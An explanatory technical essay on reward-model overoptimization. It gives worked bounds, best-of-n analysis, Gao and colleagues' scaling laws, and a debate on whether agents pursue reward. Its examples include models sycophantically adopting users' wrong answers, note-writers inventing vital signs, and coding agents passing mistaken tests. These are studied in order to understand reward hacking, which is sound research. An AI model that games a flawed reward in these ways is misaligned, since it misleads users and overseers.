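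Errors in the learned reward that cancel out on the data stop cancelling out under optimization. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarizes a result by Shapira and colleagues about flattery. At the start of optimization, whether flattery becomes more or less common depends on its covariance with the learned reward under the base policy, or roughly on whether flattering answers score higher on average. The same calculation works for any measurable property of an output, including the learned reward's own error. If that error averages zero and is unrelated to the true reward, its covariance with the learned reward equals its variance, which is positive. The average error therefore starts rising as soon as optimization begins, and the learned reward comes to overestimate the true reward on average.

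### One bad output in a thousand

Dandapanthula and colleagues' model of rare bad outputs shows how large the effect can get. As in the first section, the base policy produces bad outputs with probability ε = 0.001, and the proxy assigns them a reward of γ = 1, although their true reward is −1. Good outputs have a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.

The proxy's mean squared error starts at 0.004, and a designer who checks 200 outputs has an 82% chance of measuring an error of exactly zero. Tilting then gives bad outputs the probability

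ε × e^(βγ) / (ε × e^(βγ) + 1 − ε)

| β | Factor multiplying the odds of a bad output | Share of bad outputs | Proxy's mean squared error on the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 55 | 5.2% | 0.21 |
| 6 | 403 | 28.8% | 1.15 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 74.9% | 3.00 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 95.7% | 3.83 |

The proxy is the same function in every row. Its error grows almost a thousandfold because the policy moves to where the error is.

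The share of bad outputs also grows unevenly. It rises by 0.6 percentage points from β = 0 to β = 2, but by 46 points from β = 6 to β = 8. The share p grows at the rate p(1 − p)γ, which is 250 times as fast at 50% as at 0.1%. Someone who extrapolated from the early part of the table would therefore expect very few bad outputs at higher β.

Making bad outputs rarer in the base policy gives limited protection, because the optimization pressure β needed to make them the majority grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. At ε = 0.001, they become the majority once β passes 6.9. At one in a million, a thousand times rarer, the threshold is 13.8, only twice as high.

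Correcting most of the errors has a similarly weak effect. Suppose the bad probability is spread evenly over 1,000 outputs, and the designer corrects the rewards of 900 of them. At β = 10, the remaining 100 still receive 69% of the policy's probability. If the designer corrects 990, the remaining 10 receive 18%.

Without a KL penalty, changing γ from −0.01 to +0.01 would switch the policy with the highest proxy reward from producing only good outputs to producing only bad ones. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) analyses discontinuous jumps of this kind, in which a misspecified reward moves the policy to a qualitatively different style of behaviour. The penalty smooths the jump, so at β = 10 the same change in γ raises the share of bad outputs only from 0.09% to 0.11%.

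### Picking the best of n

The cleaning robot that chose among 1,000 possible evenings was using best-of-n sampling. This method draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without any retraining.

In the model of rare bad outputs, the method returns a bad output whenever the sample contains at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. This is 1% for n = 10, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000.

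The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n comes from looking at ranks. Let u be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below a given output. For an output drawn at random, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below some level u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n, so the density at u is n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

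log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n. For n = 1,000 the result is 5.9 nats, so even extensive search produces only a modest divergence.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers had often treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws, as with long answers from a language model. It can be much too high when there are few possible outputs. If a policy chooses between two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If there is one good output, with probability ε = 0.001, and one bad one, the true divergence of best-of-1,000 is 3.7 nats.

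Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks outputs, whereas tilting depends on how far apart their scores are. If γ were 0.001 instead of 1, so that the proxy barely preferred bad outputs, best-of-1,000 would still return one 63% of the time, but tilting at β = 10 would hardly change their frequency. Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, so an error on outputs that occur once in a billion samples is almost certainly harmless to someone who draws a thousand, however large the error is. A thesis on reinforcement learning, *The Tail and the Judge*, describes two ways that selection can fail: the pool may contain nothing worth choosing, or the judge may be wrong "precisely where it matters". The failure in the model here is entirely of the second kind, since the pool is excellent.

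Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study soft best-of-n, which connects best-of-n with the tilted policy. It draws n outputs, then picks one at random with weights e^(β × proxy reward). With 1,000 draws and β = 4, it returns a bad output about 5% of the time, close to the tilted policy's 5.2% and far below the 63% of ordinary best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues find that this smoothing reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

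### The same effect in language models

Dandapanthula and colleagues also computed the tilt for a real language model. They gave a Qwen model trivia questions in which the user had said they believed a wrong answer, and allowed it to output only the correct answer or the user's. The proxy was a copy of the model prompted to reward agreement with the user. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and tilting it towards the proxy at β = 4 raised this to 37.7%. If all the questions were alike, the proxy would have to score the wrong answer only about 0.7 points higher than the correct one to produce this increase.

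This calculation applied the formula exactly, but actual training only approximates it, as Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge. In a second experiment, they trained a small language model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, while a larger model scored the notes for completeness. The scoring rubric rewarded recorded vital signs, so the scorer overrated notes with invented ones. Before training began, the researchers showed another model eight of the small model's notes with reference scores and had it revise the rubric. They then trained the small model against the revised scorer. Over 128 updates, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and the average reference score for quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

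The reference scores came from another language model, not from physicians, so the drop in quality is less certain than the rise in inventions. The direction still matches what the formula predicts. A rare output that the scorer overrated became common, and eight typical notes had not been enough to fix the scorer.

### Long runs

So far each output has been a single step. An agent that acts over many steps can reach states the training data doesn't cover by accident as well as through optimization, because each action affects which state comes next.

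Suppose that at every step an agent has a 1% chance of leaving the states its training data cover, and that it cannot find its way back. The chance that it has left is 9.6% after 10 steps and 63% after 100, since 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. On average, a 10-step run contains about half a step in unfamiliar states and a 100-step run contains 37, so a run 10 times as long has about 70 times as many unfamiliar steps. An agent that can notice its mistakes and return to familiar states would do much better.

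Reward errors also add up over a trajectory. In an environment without randomness, tilting applies to whole trajectories, and the f in the formula is a trajectory's total proxy reward. If the proxy overrates each step of a 100-step trajectory by 0.1 points, an error a designer would probably dismiss in any single step, the total error is 10 points. At β = 1, this multiplies the odds of the trajectory by 22,026, as much as a 1-point error on a single output at β = 10.

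Divergence from the base policy accumulates in the same way. The KL divergence of a whole run is the sum of the average divergences at each step. Turning a one-in-a-thousand trajectory into a certainty takes 6.9 nats, an average of only 0.07 nats per step over 100 steps. Someone comparing the two policies one action at a time might see almost no difference.

*Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) reports a related kind of drift in language models. Its training runs used prompts from a fixed source, but the paper also measured how likely the model would be to write such prompts itself. Under a fixed limit on how far the responses could diverge, their divergence stayed nearly flat while the divergence measured on prompts kept rising. This drift did not change what the model received in training, but it could matter more for an agent that writes much of its own later input, such as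 notes or code edits that it will read again.

### What a more capable agent can reach

An overrated trajectory does no harm if the agent can't carry it out. The thermostat from the first section can't exploit its badly placed sensor until it also controls a fan. Greater capability makes more trajectories feasible in at least two ways, by giving the agent new actions and by making it reliable enough to complete long sequences of old ones.

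An agent's reliability alone can greatly affect how often optimization leads it to exploit the proxy. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, each of which has to go right. An agent that succeeds at 80% of steps completes the sequence 1.2% of the time, and an agent that succeeds at 99% completes it 82% of the time. Suppose also that both agents have the same reward function and attempt the exploit once in a thousand runs before tilting. Success earns 1 point more than ordinary behaviour, and failed attempts earn the same as ordinary behaviour. If β is 10 for both, tilting raises the share of runs with a successful exploit to 20% for the less reliable agent and 95% for the more reliable one.

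So testing a weaker agent gives little evidence of how a stronger one will behave, even in the same environment. Yudkowsky made a similar point with his example of molecular smiley-faces.

Greater capability also makes good trajectories reachable. If the more reliable agent could earn 2 points from the proxy by doing the intended task well, strong optimization would favour the task over the exploit. Greater capability therefore causes trouble when it makes an overrated trajectory reachable and the proxy scores that trajectory above the best one that does the intended task. It is hard to predict which kind of trajectory a given increase in capability will add, but there is little reason for optimism if the proxy's errors have no upper limit.

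### Does the agent have to want reward?

Some researchers object that descriptions like these misunderstand what reward does. In common training algorithms, the policy never receives the reward. A separate program runs the agent, scores its actions, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* compares this with asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding those that do, which after enough generations produces dogs that sit on command even though no dog was ever given a biscuit.

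On this view, training leaves an agent with habits that happened to earn reward, but does not necessarily make it want reward itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a circuit that makes a robot grab trash when it sees some. Rewarding the robot for putting trash away strengthens that circuit but does not obviously make the robot care about the reward signal, so we cannot assume that it would search for the highest-scoring behaviour in every new situation.

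The objection is right about what follows from the definition of reinforcement learning. But the argument in this section requires only a process that makes high-scoring behaviour more common, not an agent that wants reward. Best-of-n is such a process. Its base policy never changes and has no access to the scores, yet the procedure returns a bad output 63% of the time. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* accepts that, whatever the agent wants, training will reinforce behaviour that people approve of but would reject if they knew more.

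*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains this in terms of competing tendencies within an agent. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests contain mistakes. A tendency to write correct code gets a high reward, but a tendency that also passes the mistaken tests gets a higher one, so training favours it.

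This reply has limits, and they matter for how widely the argument applies. The most important is that training can reinforce only what the agent does at least occasionally. Suppose a bad output has a base probability of one in a million and an excess proxy reward of 1. At β = 20, the tilting formula gives it 99.8% of the optimized policy. But a training run that samples 10,000 outputs has only a 1% chance of producing it even once. The formula describes where training would end up with unlimited exploration, and actual training may stop far short of that. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without some of the exploits their rewards would favour, because they never tried them. (The bad output might still become more likely if training reinforces something similar to it, since the two would share much of the same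 network.)

The order of events can also matter, which the tilting formula doesn't account for. An agent that is penalized for trying a crude exploit early on may never try the subtle version that would have succeeded.

Selection explains why an agent repeats exploits that training reinforced, but not whether it will look for new ones after training ends. Predicting that requires knowing what the agent has learned to pursue, which we may not be able to infer from its training record. An agent that pursues reward, one that earns reward now to gain influence later, and one with a collection of narrow habits could all score equally well in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

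Some agents may pursue reward after all. *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the objection to this idea fails even for the algorithms it was meant for, because training can produce an agent that contains a learning process. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes reward-seeking as plausible because it is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about why reward is useful. Whether language models have acquired such a goal is an empirical question.

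The argument from selection is therefore strongest where the optimizer keeps running, as in training, best-of-n sampling and agents that continue to learn after release. If the designer freezes the policy and moves it to a new environment, a faulty reward function no longer directly affects its behaviour. The agent may still drive through the lava, but only because of what it learned from training on the old map.

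## When does a small error on the data guarantee a good policy?

In the model of rare bad outputs, the proxy had a mean squared error of 0.004 on the base policy's outputs, but strong optimization against it still produced almost only bad outputs. A small error on the data guarantees a good policy if the data cover the outputs that optimization will favour. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove how much coverage is enough.

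### A bound on the regret

As before, let h be the true reward, f the proxy reward, and π_f the policy that results from tilting the base policy π towards f at optimization pressure β. Let ρ be the distribution from which the designer draws the data. It may be the base policy or something else, as long as it gives some probability to every output the base policy can produce. The theorem states that

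regret ≤ (β/2) × C × (variance of h − f under ρ)

Regret here is the gap between the scores of π_h, the policy obtained by optimizing the true reward h, and π_f, the policy obtained by optimizing the proxy f. A policy's score is its average true reward minus the KL penalty. The coverage factor C depends on the blended rewards f_t = (1 − t)f + th, which move from the proxy at t = 0 to the true reward at t = 1. C is the largest value of π_{f_t}(x)/ρ(x) over all outputs x and all t from 0 to 1.

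The proof has three steps.

1. The derivation of tilting in the previous section showed that a policy's penalized score is a constant minus its KL divergence from the best policy, divided by β. The regret is therefore exactly KL(π_f, π_h)/β.
2. Following the path from f to h and differentiating the logarithm of the normalizing sum Z twice shows that the regret equals β times the integral of (1 − t) × V(t), where V(t) is the variance of h − f under the policy at stage t.
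3. The designer has no samples from the policies along the path. But an average under π_{f_t} equals an average under ρ in which each output has the weight π_{f_t}(x)/ρ(x). No weight exceeds C, so V(t) is at most C times the variance under ρ. The integral of (1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/2, which gives the bound.

The third step, called a change of measure, relates the error on the data to the error under the optimized policy. If the policy produces some output 50 times as often as it appears in the data, the designer's measurement may give the error on that output 50 times too little weight.

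The theorem uses the variance of the error instead of its average square because a constant error does no harm. A proxy that scores every answer 5 points too high leads to exactly the right policy. Variance also suits reward models trained on comparisons, because comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward.

### The bound applied to rare bad outputs

If one output in a thousand is bad and the reward function overrates it by 2 points, the error has a variance of about 0.004 on data from the base policy. This variance is the same at every β, but the coverage factor grows quickly.

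| β | Coverage factor | Bound on the regret | Actual regret | Bound from the range of the errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 6 | 288 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 957 | 19 | 1.6 | 5 |

At β = 10, the bound is 5 × 957 × 0.004, or about 19. With perfect coverage (C = 1) it would be 0.02, so nearly all of the bound comes from poor coverage. The actual regret is 1.6 points, of which 0.96 is lost true reward and 0.64 is KL penalty.

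The bound holds, but it is loose, as a comparison with the last column shows. That column gives a limit that requires no data, only the fact that the proxy's errors on any two outputs differ by at most 2 points. The variance of the error therefore can't exceed 1 under any policy, so the second step of the proof limits the regret to β/2. At β = 2, the bound from the data is more than 30 times smaller than this limit. At β = 10, the data don't improve on it, and a designer would do better to use β/2.

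Suppose instead that the designer could make half the data bad outputs. The coverage factor at β = 10 would fall to 2, and the error variance would rise from 0.004 to 1. The bound would still be 10, which is a weak guarantee. But the poor fit would be obvious, because the proxy would be wrong on half the cases reviewed. Coverage probably helps mainly by making the error visible while the designer can still correct it.

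### Coverage of a policy that does not exist yet

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded experience, faces the same problem. A policy's concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio, over all pairs of a state and an action, of the pair's probability under the policy to its probability in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to Munos and Szepesvári in 2008. If a policy spends 10% of its time on lava and lava makes up 0.1% of the data, the coefficient is at least 100. The training map in Lavaland has no lava, so the coefficient is infinite for any policy that crosses lava.

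Some guarantees require the data to cover every policy well. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this condition as uniform coverage of all the state distributions that policies can induce, which is a demanding requirement. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), by Rashidinejad and colleagues, uses only the best policy's coefficient, which is often much smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* summarizes their result as showing that a finite coefficient for the best policy is both necessary and sufficient for offline learning. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the coefficient, and if the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data.

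The offline guarantee applies to algorithms that discount high estimates where the data are thin. Plain tilting treats every score as equally reliable, so it is safe only if the data also cover the policy that the proxy leads to, including whatever the proxy overrates. This is why tilting can fail in the model of rare bad outputs, even though the data cover the best policy well. That policy produces good outputs, which make up 99.9% of the data, so its coefficient is almost exactly 1.

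Better algorithms can't remove the dependence on coverage altogether. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any method that picks an answer using only a base policy and an imperfect reward model. Let M be the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's answers, and K the coverage of some good policy that the method competes with. For any K of at least 16 that the base policy allows, they prove that some problem exists on which the method's regret is at least

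¼ × √(K × M)

With M = 0.004 and K = 100, that is 0.16 points. Huang and colleagues also construct a cautious method whose regret is within a constant factor of this limit, so the method is close to the best possible for problems of this kind.

Their K is an average ratio, weighted by how often the good policy produces each answer, whereas the theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues uses the maximum ratio. The maximum can be much larger. Suppose a good policy gives probability 0.001 to an answer that the base policy produces once in a million samples, and otherwise resembles the base policy. The maximum ratio is then 1,000, but the average is about 2.

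Neither number is available when the designer collects the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the coefficient of the best policy cannot be computed exactly from data, because that policy is unknown. The proxy-optimized policy does not exist until the designer has trained a reward model on the data.

The coverage factor has a crude limit that is known in advance, because tilting can't multiply the probability of any output by more than e^(β × range), where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. In the model, neither reward spans more than 1 point, so the coverage factor is at most 2.7 at β = 1, and the bound guarantees a regret below 0.006. At β = 10, the limit on the coverage factor rises to 22,026 and the bound on regret to 440, which is too large to be useful. So a small average error gives a useful guarantee in advance, but only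 for weak optimization.

### Average error and worst-case error

The coverage problem arises because error is averaged over a distribution, and optimization changes that distribution. A worst-case measure avoids this. Suppose the proxy is within δ of the true reward on every possible output. *PoEM* (2026) notes in a proof that swapping one reward for the other then changes the value of any policy by at most δ. So the true value of π_h is at most δ above its proxy value. That proxy value is no higher than the proxy value of π_f, which is at most δ above the true value of π_f. The regret is therefore at most 2δ, regardless of how strongly the proxy is optimized or where the data came from.

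We can tighten the bound when the error is small. An error that is always within δ of zero has a variance of at most δ² under any policy, so by the second step of the earlier proof, the regret is at most βδ²/2. With δ = 0.1 and β = 10, that is 0.05 instead of 0.2. Uniform accuracy would therefore be enough to guarantee a good policy, regardless of coverage.

Average error becomes even less informative when an answer takes many steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies models that score unfinished answers. It proves that when answers have many steps, even a low mean squared error under both the base policy and the ideal policy is too weak for the kind of guarantee that a stricter condition on the error provides. This holds for any algorithm that only samples the base model and queries the scorer.

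A finite sample can't show that a proxy is accurate everywhere, because the error on an unchecked output could be anything, but it can show that errors are rare. If a designer reviews n random outputs and finds nothing wrong, the share of overrated outputs is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 200 reviews that is 1.5%. If the proxy also never scores a bad output more than 1 point above a good one, overrated outputs this common can't become the majority until β reaches 4.2. To rule out a bad majority at β = 10, the designer would need about 66,000 reviews without an error, and at β = 20 about 1.5 billion. The number of reviews needed grows exponentially with the optimization pressure, and no number is enough for every β.

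Guaranteeing accuracy everywhere requires assumptions about the unchecked cases, and plausible assumptions help surprisingly little. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) shows that, even if the true reward is a neural network of known size and shape, the number of samples any training method needs to guarantee a given accuracy on every input grows exponentially with the number of layers and with the number of inputs, for standard networks. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) makes the weaker assumption that neural networks can approximate the function well. Guaranteeing an error of at most δ everywhere for a function of d inputs then takes on the order of (1/δ)^d samples. For 10 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is roughly 10 billion samples, and language models have thousands of inputs.

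However, these worst-case results show only that at least one function in the class would be too hard for the designer to learn, and human preferences may well be easier. The results also require accuracy on every input, while a designer needs it only on inputs the agent can reach. So they rule out a guarantee based on such general assumptions, but don't show how accurate real reward models are.

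### When can more proxy reward never mean less true reward?

All of the guarantees so far allow some loss. Exact safety would require a proxy that is unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. Whether a useful one exists depends on the set of policies being considered.

The household robot from the first section shows why. Each room it cleans is worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that ignores only the kitchen is harmless as long as the robot follows one fixed list of rooms, but it can fail when the robot randomizes. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, on 60% of evenings, while another cleans the attic on 50% of evenings and the kitchen on all of them. The proxy scores the first policy higher (0.6 points to 0.5), but the owner prefers the second (1.5 points to 0.6).

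As the first section mentioned, only constant proxies and perfect rankings are unhackable over the set of all randomized policies. The theorem also covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small variation on it. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so the true and proxy rewards are both linear in these frequencies. Unless they increase in exactly the same direction, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. For the household robot, cleaning the kitchen slightly more often and the attic slightly less is enough.

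Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies even if we ignore bad policies. It covers the set of all policies whose value is within some margin of the best, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because each contains an open set.

According to the original theorem, however, if a finite set of policies contains at least two that behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this holds only if the policies' frequencies don't all lie on a single line. The frequencies of two policies always do, so a proxy can only rank the policies as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or rank them equally. The same is true of three policies that clean one room on 0%, 50% and 100% of evenings, because their frequencies also lie on a line.

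With the condition added, the original proof works. It gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so at the first tie the changed reward ranks some policies equally that the true reward ranks differently, but it hasn't reversed the order of any. If the frequencies don't lie on a line, the reward can be changed in a way that keeps the first tie from making all the policies equal. The result covers deterministic policies in a finite environment, since there are finitely many of them. However, it is hard to see how a designer would use it, because the construction starts from the true reward.

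### Agents that plan with a learned world model

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the question to agents that have a correct reward but predict the effects of their actions imperfectly. Such an agent plans with a world model, a learned predictor of the next state. The paper calls the model exploitable if some policy has a higher expected total reward than another under the model but a lower one in reality.

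A policy's value is linear in the reward but not in the probabilities of moving between states, so the proof for rewards doesn't carry over directly to world models. The paper instead compares how a policy's value in the model and its value in reality change as the policy changes. If the two values increase in different directions at some policy, a small step raises one and lowers the other. If they increase in the same direction everywhere, the model and reality must give the same ranking of all policies. The paper concludes that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or one of the two rankings ties them all. The same result for rewards follows as a special case.

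For finite sets of policies, the paper finds no counterpart to the theorem about proxies. Its counterexample has three policies: one earns a point at every step, one earns points in only one of two states, and one never earns anything. Every possible world model ranks them in that order, so any unexploitable model is also equivalent to reality. This particular failure is harmless, since even a terrible model ranks the policies correctly.

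The paper's more practical result tolerates small reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model never misplaces more than a share δ of the probability of what happens next. Then the model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε points each, as long as the agent's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is no longer than

½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

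For a tolerance of 1 point and a δ of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps means reducing δ to 0.01%, so planning about ten times as far requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate. Because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, finite data isn't enough to guarantee that it is small without further assumptions.

### Is exact safety too strict a standard?

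Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats both kinds of disagreement alike. A complicated behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward makes a proxy hackable, but an optimizer is unlikely to find it. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. Simple behaviours of this kind are more worrying, because they may appear early in training and lead the designer to trust the proxy. The definition also ignores the size of a reversal. If the proxy value of every policy is within δ of its true value, no reversal can lower the true reward by more than 2δ, but the proxy still counts as hackable.

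An advantage of the strict version is that it assumes nothing about the optimizer. Training often ends at a policy that is not optimal even for the proxy, and improvements can arrive suddenly, so a guarantee that covers only the best policies might not cover the one that training produces. That would be a good reason to want an unhackable proxy if useful ones existed. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and therefore can't be safely optimized. But being hackable makes a reward unsafe to optimize only if "safely" means without any reversal, which few designers would insist on.

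It is more useful to compare only the policies before and after optimization, as *Correlated Proxies* does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to the same kind of pair. Its method repeatedly corrects a proxy using comparisons between the optimized policy and a reference policy. The researchers prove that once the optimized policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy by the true reward, so the corrected proxy is unhackable for that pair. The proof assumes that people's comparisons are noiseless and reflect how much each action falls short of the best one, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption for their own experiments.

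## How does true performance change as optimization gets stronger?

The guarantees in the previous section limit how much true reward can be lost, but they don't describe how it changes as optimization gets stronger. The cleaning robot's true reward nearly doubled and then collapsed. That robot had only four possible evenings and a known true reward. To draw the same curve for a language model, researchers need the true reward of thousands of answers at each level of optimization, and paying people to judge them all would be very expensive.

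### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judgments by using a reward model in their place. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, and they defined its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90%. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others.

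One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 versus 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single questions fluctuate like this, and a regular curve appears only in averages over many questions.

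### Two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues set the base policy's average gold score to 0 and found that the average score R after optimization closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. This β is different from the one used for optimization pressure in earlier sections. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down.

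True performance peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β × e^(α/β − 1). Past the peak, performance falls back to the base policy's level at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

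The table below applies the best-of-n formula with invented coefficients (α = 0.8 and two values of β). The gold score is in standard deviations.

| n | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold score if β = 0.2 | Gold score if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 1.53 |

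With β = 0.2, the score peaks at about 148 samples. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to about 24 million samples, more than almost anyone would use.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several, not by deriving them from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the base policy, where its slope becomes infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), accurately predicted the new gold scores when they extended the search to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores, which are usually the only ones available outside an experiment.

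### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies gave better results. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for every proxy, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's location, a small reduction in β can move the peak a long way. If α is 0.8, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 28 and raises its height from 1.09 to 1.59.

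More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over a data set gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both policies. The earlier argument that a more capable agent can reach more exploits was mainly about long sequences of actions, whereas each answer here is a single step, so this result may not contradict it. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically,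 and warned that the laws may not hold for models that can. Results from two policy sizes in 2022 are also weak evidence about current agents.

### Why the curve turns down

Noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and both average zero. Then outputs with a proxy score of x have an average true reward of

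x × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is real. The designer will be disappointed, but more proxy reward still brings more true reward. (Noise with heavier tails can behave differently, as the next section explains.)

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Their example resembles the straight-line reward model from earlier, which kept rewarding length after it had stopped helping. They think ordinary noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which affects α, and errors on unfamiliar answers determine β. This explanation fits the finding that β falls as proxy models get larger, but they did not test it directly.

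### How much does more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the designer allows.

Their theory uses a simple model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The base policy picks a relevant answer without knowing anything about the rewards. The optimized policy can use the comparisons in any way, but its average KL divergence from the base policy can't exceed K. Its average gain is then at most

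σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof derives a limit from K and a limit from M, and the smaller one applies.

The limit from K uses a standard inequality. For any function g, the average of g under the optimized policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under the base policy. Let g be t times the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. Because the base policy picks blindly, the average of e^g is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing through by t gives

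gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This helps explain why the gold scores in the earlier experiments at first rose roughly in proportion to d, since √K is the largest possible d.

The limit from M starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which at most 2pM are relevant to a prompt on average. The data contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average lead over the mean of the best relevant answer in the data, counted as zero if no such answer beats the mean. Call this lead Z. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^g over the relevant answers in the data, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives

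gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier bound with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

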